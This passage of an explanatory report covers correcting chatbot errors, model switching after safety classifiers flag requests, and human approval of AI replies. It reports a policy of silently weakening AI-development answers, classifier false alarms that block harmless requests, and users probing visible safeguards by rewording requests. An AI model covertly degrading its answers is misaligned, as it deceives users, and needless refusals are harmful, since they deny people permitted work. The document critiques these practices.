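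These results concern misunderstood requests, whereas the paracetamol reply contains a factual omission. Loci also needs a complete list of what the user might want, which exists for flights but not for open-ended medical questions. A company that sends a correction already knows where the first error is, but it doesn't know which later turns depend on that error. The choice between removing, asking and keeping applies to those turns as well.

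Deleting too much matters less when the assistant can easily get the information back. When users were looking for things like a cheap hotel, removing every suspect turn was the quickest approach because the assistant could ask again. When the game was to identify one of 200 bird species, that approach took 217 further exchanges, compared with 21 for the flexible approach. In the paracetamol conversation, deleting the faulty reply would lose little information, but restarting would lose the mention of the cold remedy that makes the correction necessary.

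### Correcting the model while it is working

A check on one reply may finish while the model is working on the next. The software can let the model finish, stop it and start the reply again, or insert the correction into the unfinished work. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested insertion on models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

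Researchers gave models maths and programming problems with a condition changed or left out, then inserted the correct information between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning. The models needed this update to solve the problem correctly. Accuracy fell by up to 60% compared with solving the complete problem from the start, and it generally fell more when the update came later.

The researchers attribute roughly 80% of the errors after such updates to what they call self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and continues its original reasoning. In one problem, the update changed a range of scores from 0–y to 1–y. The model recognized the change but kept returning to the original wording. Models showed self-doubt even though the instructions had warned them to expect updates. The tendency varied between models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS showed very little of it.

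After the update, Wu and colleagues added a sentence in the model's voice, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user and that it needed to change its reasoning. This eliminated the loss of accuracy on two sets of easier maths problems and reduced it on harder maths and programming problems. A paraphrase worked about as well.

The researchers also compared two places for the update. They either inserted it directly into the reasoning in the assistant's turn, or ended the reasoning and added it as a new user message. Compared with the user message, the update in the assistant's turn gave slightly better results with the extra sentence and worse results without it. The user message had no such sentence, so its slight disadvantage may have nothing to do with its position. The comparison is also uneven because some models, such as Qwen3, had trouble with the format after a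 new user message.

For a company, the wording of a correction therefore seems to matter at least as much as its position in the conversation. A correction in the history should state that it is verified and overrides the earlier answer. If corrections appear in the user's turn, a user could type a fake one in the same form, a risk the experiment didn't measure. A system message partway through the conversation, which Anthropic allows, would avoid this, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that position.

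Insertion can save a lot of work compared with starting again. A model that starts again after finishing 90% of its reasoning will write about 190% of the usual amount. With the extra sentence, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% on the programming problems, even for late updates. But restarting a short reply about headaches takes so little work that insertion is hardly worth the risk.

### Why the first answer keeps its influence

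People have a similar problem with corrections, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. As *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) defines it, information that people first believed continues to affect their memory, reasoning and decisions after it is explicitly retracted.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that a correction does not entirely remove the effect of a false claim. The average influence that remained after correction was small. It corresponded to a correlation of −0.05, or about 0.25% of the variation in people's answers, and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

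The conditions that weaken corrections are common in chatbot conversations. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. A user who relies on a chatbot probably considers it credible. If the wrong answer stays in the history, the model may repeat it, and a correction sent the next day comes after a long gap. But corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, as a follow-up correction does.

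Researchers have disagreed about whether corrections work for scientific claims. A meta-analysis of 75 studies by Chan and Albarracín found an average benefit of only 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argue that this result came from averaging two different kinds of effect. One kind comes from comparing corrected people with people who heard only the false claim, and measures how much the correction helped. The other comes from comparing corrected people with people who never heard the claim, and measures how much influence the claim still has. A good correction gives a positive result in the first comparison and a slightly negative one in the second, so the average can be close to zero even though the correction worked. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: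 Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, explain that they combined different research approaches to judge how well debunking works overall.

The criticism by Butler and colleagues is persuasive for a company deciding whether to send a correction. Once the user has read the wrong answer, the realistic alternative is silence, so the first comparison is the relevant one. The second shows how much better it would have been to hold the reply.

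Psychologists used to worry that repeating a false claim in a correction would make the claim more believable by making it more familiar. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) reports that later studies failed to reproduce this backfire effect, and that reminding people of the false claim can help them remember the correction. A late correction can therefore safely repeat the earlier advice, and it needs to do so anyway if the conversation has moved on.

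A retraction is less effective without an explanation. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* gives two reasons. People use a claim to make sense of events, and if a correction removes it without offering an alternative, they tend to keep relying on the claim. They may also remember the claim but forget that it was wrong, because the claim and the correction are only loosely linked in memory. "Please disregard my earlier answer about paracetamol" leaves the user with no advice for their headache and no reason to remember when they next consider taking the drug. A correction that says their cold remedy may also contain paracetamol gives them something to check.

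### Does it matter who makes the correction?

Conversation analysts use the word *repair* for how people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. In 1977 Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described a preference for self-repair in human conversation. Speakers usually correct their own errors, and listeners tend to give them the chance. Oh and colleagues built this preference into Jarvis, which is why it waits before it speaks. People also tend to make repairs close to the error, often in the same turn. A chatbot that corrects itself two turns later is still repairing its own error, but later than people usually would, which is another reason for the correction to say what it is correcting.

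In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested whether the preference for self-correction extends to chatbots. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false statement, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came after more small talk, when the topic had already changed. Drew corrected itself for one group, while the others got the correction from a web page or from another chatbot, Dr. Kerry.

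All three methods reduced belief in the false statement about equally, but participants trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. The ratings are out of 7.

| Who made the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences are moderately large, at about 0.6 standard deviations. Several participants said correcting a mistake made Drew seem more honest, and one said it reinforced their trust. Participants who felt more connected to Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction.

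Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixes an error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. Their experiment doesn't quite show that, because Drew made a mistake in every group. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, and fallen least when Drew corrected itself. The published statistics also imply that the trust comparison included only 102 of the 120 participants. With about 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger differences, so the three methods may still differ in how well they change beliefs. Walter and Tukachinsky's larger body of evidence favours corrections from the original source.

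The stakes in the experiment were also low, because nobody had acted on Drew's advice. A user who has already taken eight tablets may be less forgiving. Drew made only one such error in about 15 minutes. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures, while evidence that the system had improved worked much better. A chatbot that keeps correcting itself could therefore lose the benefit that Drew gained from correcting itself once.

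## What happens when a different model takes over the conversation?

A company can have another model answer a flagged message instead of refusing it or correcting the reply later. This is easy to arrange because a model starts afresh for every reply. The software sends the second model the conversation history it would have sent to the first. If the user mentioned a cold remedy ten minutes ago, the second model can see that message.

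When a different model takes over, it can't use the first model's stored calculations, so it has to process the whole conversation again. It may not receive the reasoning that the first model wrote but didn't show the user. It also has its own abilities and manner, which come mostly from training. To the user, the chatbot still seems to remember the conversation but may suddenly seem less capable, more careful or less friendly.

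### How Claude switches models

Anthropic's current switching system covers Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Checkers screen every request, and Anthropic lists three subjects that can lead to a switch: offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware; areas of biology that can help or harm, such as virology and drug design; and a narrow set of tasks in developing cutting-edge language models. When a checker flags a request, the software runs it again on a less capable Opus model in the same conversation. Biology and AI-development requests go to Opus 5, and cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. A notice announces the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.

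The app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, even if the next question is about cooking. The user can choose Fable again from the menu, but the flagged request is still in the history, so it may set off the checker again. Anthropic says editing the earlier message before retrying often helps.

A block can also come from text the user never typed. The checkers review everything the model reads, including its saved memory, uploaded files, web search results and material from connected services. Someone who asks for a summary of a news article about a computer virus could trigger a switch because the page quotes some of the malicious code. That user may have trouble working out what to edit.

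If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead. They can then rewrite the message and try Fable again, or send the same message to a less capable model. This takes more effort, but they know in advance which model will answer. A novelist who wants a whole chapter in one voice might prefer the pause, while someone with a quick question about lab results probably just wants an answer.

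The software rejects some requests instead of switching models. These include attempts to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train another model.

Switching is no longer limited to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5 on biology and AI development. Opus 5 has stricter cybersecurity checks of its own, which probably explains why Fable's cybersecurity requests skip it.

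### How often it happens and what it costs

When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes both false alarms and correct triggers, and the rate can be higher for some kinds of work. On its help page, Anthropic tells people with cybersecurity tasks to expect high rates and advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable for research.

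Biology had the most obvious false alarms, and Anthropic had expected them. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that the update had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its testing.

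The 85% figure measures the fall in the number of switches, not how many of the remaining switches are false alarms or how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions, and acknowledges that some low-risk requests will continue to trigger it.

Switching to a weaker model is intended when an alarm is correct, but after a false alarm the user loses whatever the stronger model would have done better. Anthropic's system card gives a rough measure of this loss from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without these safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Opus 4.8 finishing the task in the 20.9% of attempts that hit a safety refusal.

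If the switched attempts had lost only the average gap between the two models, which is 5.3 points, Fable 5 should have scored

88.0 − 0.209 × 5.3 = 86.9%

It actually scored 2.6 points less than that. Taking over a half-finished task may itself hurt performance. However, the tasks that set off a cybersecurity checker are likely to be the ones where Opus 4.8 is furthest behind Mythos 5, which is far better at developing attacks on software, according to the system card. With about 445 attempts per model, the difference could also be due to chance.

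### When the block comes in mid-reply

Anthropic decides what happens after a block in its own apps, but developers who build chatbots on its models have to enable switching to another model themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when switching is enabled and the checker stops a reply that has already begun to stream.

Suppose a checker stops the paracetamol reply after two seconds, when 75 tokens are on the screen. (Anthropic's checkers look for other dangers, but the mechanism would be the same.) The software ends the first model's text and inserts a fallback block, a small record of which model stopped, which model will continue and the category of the problem. The second model receives the request, the conversation history and the 75 tokens, and continues the reply from there in the same stream.

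The user receives a single reply written by two models. Because the fallback block is data rather than text, the user can see that the model changed only if the developer's chat window shows the change.

The second model doesn't receive the first one's hidden reasoning. If the first model had worked out that the cold remedy counts towards the daily limit but hadn't yet mentioned it, the second has to work that out again from the conversation history. It also doesn't receive any request the first model had made to run a program, such as a search for the remedy's ingredients.

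When the user sends another message, the developer sends the reply back to the API (the interface through which software uses the models) as part of the history. The developer leaves out the first model's reasoning and any program request that never got a result, but keeps the text from both models and the fallback block. The block has to stay in exactly the same place because the API uses its position to check the reasoning on either side.

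When the second model continues from the first model's words and the first 75 tokens contain a mistake, it has to contradict a sentence that appears to be its own. This doesn't happen when the developer requests the whole reply at once instead of streaming it, because the API leaves out the fragment and the second model writes a new answer without seeing it. The user waits for both attempts but never reads the abandoned one.

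After a switch, the API records which model answered and sends later turns of the conversation straight to that model for about an hour, as long as the developer keeps fallback turned on. If each turn went to the first model instead, it would probably decline again, and the developer would pay for the wasted attempt. To recognise the conversation, the API stores a short code calculated from its opening part, called a hash, rather than the text itself.

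These later turns contain no fallback block, because no model declined anything during them. If a chat window shows a notice only when it finds a fallback block, the user will see one at the switch but none while the second model keeps answering. The developer can avoid this by reading the model's name, which comes with every response. The routing isn't guaranteed, so the first model may return at any time. A user who comes back after a break could get Fable again without asking for it, whereas in Anthropic's apps the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it.

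When a reply is blocked and no fallback model takes over, the developer is left with only a fragment of it. This happens if the developer hasn't turned fallback on, the category has no recommended second model, the second model is too busy, or every model on the list declines. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. Deleting it from the data is simple, but if the user has already seen it, the developer also has to retract it in the chat window.

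Developers can easily overlook these blocks because the API reports a refusal as a successful response. If they monitor only for errors, they won't notice that users are getting nothing. When a checker blocks a request before any text appears, Anthropic still charges for it if the subject is biology, AI development or hidden reasoning, even if the block was a false alarm. The company says these categories have the fewest false alarms.

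### The dispute over hidden limits

Fable 5's original safeguard for AI-development requests kept the same model but weakened its answers without telling the user. Anthropic limited these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

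The overall rate of 0.03% is less reassuring if the weakened answers went to only a few organisations. If 0.1% of organisations received all of them and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03% ÷ 0.1%). Companies that build language models probably send far more than average, so the true share was likely lower, but it could still have been hundreds of times the overall rate.

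Goldman quoted two of the people who objected in June 2026. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, flagged requests visibly switched to Opus 4.8, and developers received a reason for the refusal.

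*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained to developers why it had hidden the limits. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until they no longer get a notice, and so learn where the limit is. A visible classifier therefore has to catch many variations, which takes time to develop and tends to produce more false alarms. A hidden one gives no such feedback, so the company could aim it narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

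The argument makes sense for the number of false alarms, but each hidden one harms the user more. mkotlikov argues in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that a user who sees a mistaken refusal can recover by finding another way. Nobody can detect a mistaken silent degradation. A programmer who gets a poor answer about training on several processors might blame the question, the difficulty of the task or the model's ordinary limits, and then spend two days debugging code that another model would have written correctly.

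In terms of harm to users, hidden limits are better only if

N_h × C_h < N_v × C_v

where N is the number of false alarms, C is the average cost of each, and the letters h and v stand for hidden and visible. If hiding the safeguard cuts false alarms to a tenth, it still does more harm overall when each hidden one costs more than ten times as much. Rewording a request after a visible refusal might take a minute, so a hidden false alarm that wastes even 15 minutes would be enough.

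This comparison leaves out two further drawbacks of secrecy. Users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the company has to rely on its own tests to find them. And once people know that hidden limits exist, they have reason to doubt every weak answer on the subject, including those the safeguard didn't affect.

Hidden changes can also cause problems inside the model. According to the system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that looked like distress. Anthropic says the version it released didn't increase signs of distress.

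The spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms after the change. By September 2026, however, Anthropic was listing AI development among the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates. It hasn't published those rates, so they can't be compared with the hidden version's, but a visible safeguard evidently doesn't have to stay prone to false alarms.

Making the limits visible lets users find a better tool, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have limited them at all. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a forum post, identifies two causes of the anger, one being that Anthropic withheld its latest capabilities from AI research in particular. Willison welcomed the new notice but thought it would be much better to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

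### How ChatGPT redirected emotional messages

OpenAI had started its own dispute about switching models nine months earlier. Many of its users were attached to GPT-4o, an older model with a warm manner. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages.

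Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". Turley said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics. It routed each message separately, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

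The Decoder reported that users got no notice when this happened. Asking the chatbot wasn't a reliable way to find out. The user first had to suspect a switch, and because the system chose a model for each message, the model that answered "Which model are you?" might not have written the previous reply. The Decoder also described one user's tests, which suggested that questions about the model's own persona could themselves trigger a switch.

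The table compares this system with Anthropic's two arrangements.

| | Claude Fable fallback, late 2026 | Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | ChatGPT safety routing, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cybersecurity, biology or AI development | AI development | Sensitive or emotional messages |
| Who answers | An Opus model | Fable 5, with weaker answers | GPT-5 or a reasoning model |
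| How long it lasts | Until the user switches back | While the request is of that kind | One message at a time |
| What the user learns | A notice and the model's name | Nothing | The model's name, if the user asks |
| Can the user avoid it? | Yes, by choosing a pause | No | No |

Anthropic switches models to keep dangerous knowledge from the user, so the second model is deliberately less capable. OpenAI switched to give the user a more careful answer, and it said the second model was better at the task. That may well have been true for someone in acute distress, but a person who was only sad about a breakup lost the model they had chosen and didn't find out why.

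### Who complained, and what the complaints can show

The published reactions were overwhelmingly negative. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". In November 2025, OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new GPT-5.1 model. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments within hours. Most of the replies were sharply critical, and the biggest complaint was the routing. People reported being switched to another model after venting about work or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some who used ChatGPT to manage stress or organise their thoughts said the changes had made it harder to rely on.

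At least some switches were visible afterwards to users who noticed a label on the reply. In the Reddit discussion, people mentioned answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", and a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes replies labelled "GPT-5 used" in the middle of a conversation. But users can't tell from a model's name what triggered the switch or whether their next message will trigger it again.

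These complaints are good evidence that switches happened on harmless messages and that some people minded a great deal, but they can't show how common either was. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's Reddit forum attracts engaged and technically skilled users, while most ChatGPT users never choose a model. Someone who has never heard of GPT-4o wouldn't miss it, though they might still notice a change of tone. People whom the routing helped are also hard to count, because someone who got a better answer during a crisis would have no reason to know about the switch or to write about it.

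To find out how typical users react, OpenAI could have let the original model answer a random sample of flagged messages and compared how users in the two groups continued their conversations. This would be ethically problematic for messages about suicide, but easier to justify for the mild cases that people complained about, such as venting about a bad day at work.

### Where ChatGPT's routing stands now

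OpenAI has gradually moved from switching models towards improving the default one. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model that answers without lengthy reasoning. The company said the updated model handled distress as well as the reasoning model did, and began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits the update with a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. That reduction reflects the improvement in the default model, not the effect of switching models.

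Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. Storyboard18 (2025) concluded that this removed the safeguard for sensitive conversations, and reported OpenAI's view that the new GPT-5.2 Instant could handle them. The loss may have been smaller than that suggests, because OpenAI had been sending such conversations to an Instant model since October, so switching already changed little for people using that model.

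GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so nobody can be redirected away from it there anymore. In its release notes up to August 2026, OpenAI has not announced an end to safety routing for people who pay to choose a model, and it may still apply to some of them. The company's recent work has concentrated on the default model. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that its latest updates had improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The tests used deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary chats.

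### Did the newer models have less empathy?

Many of GPT-4o's admirers said that its successors were cold and lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, comparing GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, including grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a lonely retiree who chats with an AI companion every day. Each scenario had ten fixed user messages, and each model went through it five times, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies in total.

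An automatic judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier turns into account. The table gives the averages for three of them.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.115), while the other two did. GPT-5-mini recognised danger more reliably than GPT-4o, but it also more often gave advice that the judge thought should come from a professional.

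The gaps were much larger at particular moments. In a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. All the models scored well again by the end of most conversations, so an average over ten turns hides the difference. GPT-4o did better in the scenario about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for the safety of its advice compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. Each comparison is based on five conversations per model.

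Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and so was occasionally strikingly warm, and that people remembered those moments. This is possible, but their data give it little support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63), and o4-mini's varied more than either.

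The result on empathy is weaker than the title suggests. All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The judge was a language model on a platform that the first author's company sells, and nobody had yet compared its scores with those of human experts. It may have given high scores to replies that expressed the right sentiments but felt mechanical, so "cold" may be an accurate description of something the scores don't measure. The user messages were also fixed in advance, so the simulated users couldn't become attached to a model or object when it changed.

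The experiment also ran each model through whole conversations without switching, so it can't show how a person feels when GPT-4o writes five replies and another model writes the sixth. It didn't include the larger models that ChatGPT mainly sent sensitive messages to. The results do suggest that after a switch, the newer model would be more likely to detect a user's hints at self-harm, but may give advice that goes too far when a user asks how to handle a panic attack.

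### Keeping the same voice

Switching models can upset users even if the second model's answers are better, because some users value the familiar voice. Keeman and Keeman cite research on the companion app Replika, whose users reported feeling loss and betrayal after an update abruptly changed the character's behaviour, even though their past conversations were still there.

Companies also replace models for reasons other than safety. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on their successors. OpenAI warns that answers may differ when people return to older chats, because newer models now run them. Someone who reopens a conversation can therefore get a reply in an unfamiliar style after a routine replacement, just as they can after a safety switch.

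The first model's replies, which remain in the history, might soften the change, since a model tends to continue in the style of the text before it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment with fictional characters suggests that this effect is limited, because the models gradually returned to their ordinary behaviour even after dozens of replies in character. A company could also give the second model written instructions about tone. That would make the switch less jarring but also harder to notice, so the switch would need a clear label.

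Switching models one message at a time makes the problem worse. Suppose a user describes a bad week, says in the second message that they can't see the point of anything, and then asks for a dinner recipe. With ChatGPT's system, GPT-4o might write the first reply, GPT-5 the second and GPT-4o the third. The tone would change twice in three replies, and the first change would come just after the hardest thing the user had said. Anthropic's apps switch models only once, but then the weaker model also answers the question about dinner.

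## What happens when a human approves the replies or takes over the chat?

A company can also have a person intervene instead of another model. The person can read each reply and decide whether to send it, or take over only when something goes wrong. Approving every reply is much more work, but the user sees only checked replies. A trial in British schools tested approval, and an experiment on a Chinese shopping site tested takeover.

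### Approving every reply

Eedi is an online maths platform that British secondary schools use in lessons. Each of its multiple-choice questions has three wrong options, each of which points to a particular misconception. In May and June 2025, Eedi and Google tested an AI tutor on the platform with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 from five schools. The tutor was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. The LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) describe the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

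The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform randomly chose between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM under supervision. In supervised sessions, each message LearnLM drafted was held until one of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved, edited or replaced it.

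The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. Many of the other 926 needed little editing. The median edit changed 59 characters, and about 8% of edits changed only one or two, usually to delete an emoji. The researchers classified 44.3% of the edits as mainly about pacing, 33.6% as mainly about factual or contextual clarity, and 19.5% as mainly about tone or persona.

Most of the pacing edits let a pupil move on. LearnLM had instructions to teach by asking questions, and it tended to keep asking them after the pupil had found the answer. In one draft, it confirmed that a pupil's answer was correct and then asked why. The tutor deleted the question and explained the step in one sentence. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem, and one said that frustrated pupils "lost complete interest in the question". Tutors also made the tone more personal, for example by greeting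 a pupil they had helped before. LearnLM couldn't do this because it had no record of earlier sessions.

Tutors changed some drafts because the pacing or tone was wrong for the pupil at that moment. Nearly all of these drafts contained nothing false or harmful, so an automatic checker for errors and danger would have passed them.

Among 3,617 drafts, the tutors found none that were harmful and only five (about 0.1%) with factual errors. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and another contained a word in Chinese characters. However, the tutors looked for errors by rereading the drafts that someone had edited or rewritten, so the count probably leaves out any mistakes that a tutor had approved.

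### Did the pupils learn more?

The table gives estimated success rates after each kind of support, adjusted for how well pupils did before the trial. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the ranges in which the true rate lies with 95% probability according to the researchers' model.

| Support after a mistake | Same question right on the second try | Any later question in the unit right | First question of the next unit right |
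|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% [63.8, 66.9] | 86.8% [85.7, 88.0] | 56.2% [54.2, 58.2] |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% [88.5, 93.6] | 94.9% [92.6, 96.8] | 60.7% [55.8, 65.4] |
| LearnLM with a tutor's approval | 93.0% [90.4, 95.3] | 95.4% [93.1, 97.1] | 66.2% [61.1, 71.2] |

Supervised LearnLM did about as well as a human tutor on the first two measures. On the third, which tested whether pupils could use what they had learned on a new topic, it did better by 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%, but the data are also compatible with no difference. The 704 observations came from at most 74 pupils, so they are less informative than observations from 704 different pupils would be.

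Eedi's *AI in Education #7* reports a possible explanation from Bibi Groot, Eedi's behavioural scientist. LearnLM asked pupils to work out where they had gone wrong, while experienced teachers tended to identify the misconception and fix it as fast as possible. If Groot is right, the tutors' edits may have kept some pupils from giving up by cutting the questions short, but may also have deprived others of the effort that makes learning last.

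The trial doesn't show what the teacher's approval added, because it compared a teacher working with LearnLM to a teacher working alone, and no pupils used LearnLM without supervision. Approval may have mattered even though most drafts were sent unedited, since the pupils who most needed a person may have been those who received the quarter that were edited. The results also don't show that AI tutors generally match human ones. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports a study in which AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

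### How long approval takes

The researchers didn't publish how long pupils waited for a tutor to approve a message. Pupils could cancel a session before the first message arrived and get a written hint instead, but the results count these cases with the other hints, so they don't show how many pupils gave up waiting.

The length of the sessions gives a rough upper limit on the average wait for a reply. Supervised sessions took 5.1 minutes on average, compared with 3.9 minutes for tutors working alone, and typically had about eight turns. If each turn consisted of a pupil's message and a reply, an exchange took about 38 seconds. That includes the pupil's reading, thinking and typing, so the average wait must have been shorter. Some of the extra 1.2 minutes probably came from LearnLM's additional questions rather than from waiting.

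After the trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation to find out how many pupils a tutor could help at once. Six tutors played pupils and started a new chat every minute. Another six answered them until they asked for help or left someone without a reply for more than a minute. Tutors managed an average of 2.3 simultaneous chats alone and 3.5 with LearnLM's drafts. The number of sessions per hour is

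simultaneous chats × 60 / minutes per session

which gives 2.3 × 60 / 3.9 = 35.4 for tutors alone and 3.5 × 60 / 5.1 = 41.2 with LearnLM. A tutor could therefore help about 16% more pupils per hour, although each session took 31% longer. The estimated cost fell from £1.00 to £0.86 per session, almost all of it the tutor's pay.

At 41 sessions an hour with eight messages each, a tutor approves about 330 messages an hour, or one every 11 seconds. A tutor can keep up because LearnLM had instructions to keep its messages to one line where possible. The paracetamol reply would take almost a minute just to read, and a pharmacist approving it would also have to read the earlier turns to notice the cold remedy. The user would wait far longer than the 20 seconds that Tan and colleagues tested.

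Speed also affects how carefully people check. There were five known errors in 3,617 drafts, so a tutor who approves 330 an hour would see one about every two hours. A tutor who approves hundreds of correct messages in a row may start to skim, but the trial didn't measure whether that happened.

### The second Eedi trial

Eedi and Google ran a larger trial in spring 2026, with 1,525 pupils from ten schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Each pupil stayed in one of four groups: fixed materials, a human tutor alone, a supervised AI tutor that knew only the current question and misconception, or a supervised AI tutor that also knew the pupil's history. The main outcome was a standardised maths test taken before and after, which should measure lasting learning better than the next question in a quiz.

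Eedi first promised results for summer 2026 and later for September, but none appear to have been published by early December. The results should show whether the first trial's advantage holds up, but not what supervision contributes, because a tutor again reviewed every message in both AI groups. They could be more informative about workload. In the first trial, tutors switched between supervising and tutoring within the same hour, so the time each took could not be separated. According to the new trial's official registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), tutors would instead change groups from day to day.

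Eedi eventually wants the AI to talk to pupils without a tutor approving every message, and to alert a tutor when a conversation goes off track. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested this kind of arrangement in 2024.

### Taking over only when needed

Alibaba runs Taobao, a shopping site comparable to Amazon's marketplace. Its customer service workers answer questions about topics such as payments and refunds by text chat. In May 2024, the company developed an AI agent that could handle some standard problems by itself, and tested it on real customers from 15 to 31 August. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

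The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats, including two weeks before the AI was switched on. The company randomly gave the AI to 302 workers, while the other 345 continued to answer every chat themselves. The AI could attempt only 5.8% of the chats. When one of these went to a worker who had the AI, the AI answered and the worker supervised. Those workers handled their other chats without the AI.

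One algorithm checked whether a customer's problem had moved beyond what the AI could do, and another checked for signs of frustration or doubt. Either could transfer the chat to a worker, and workers could also step in on their own judgement before an alarm. In a sample chat, a customer complains that a refund is too small, and the AI replies that the refund went through without any problem. A worker takes over in the fourth exchange, finds that the refund left out a service fee, and refunds the rest.

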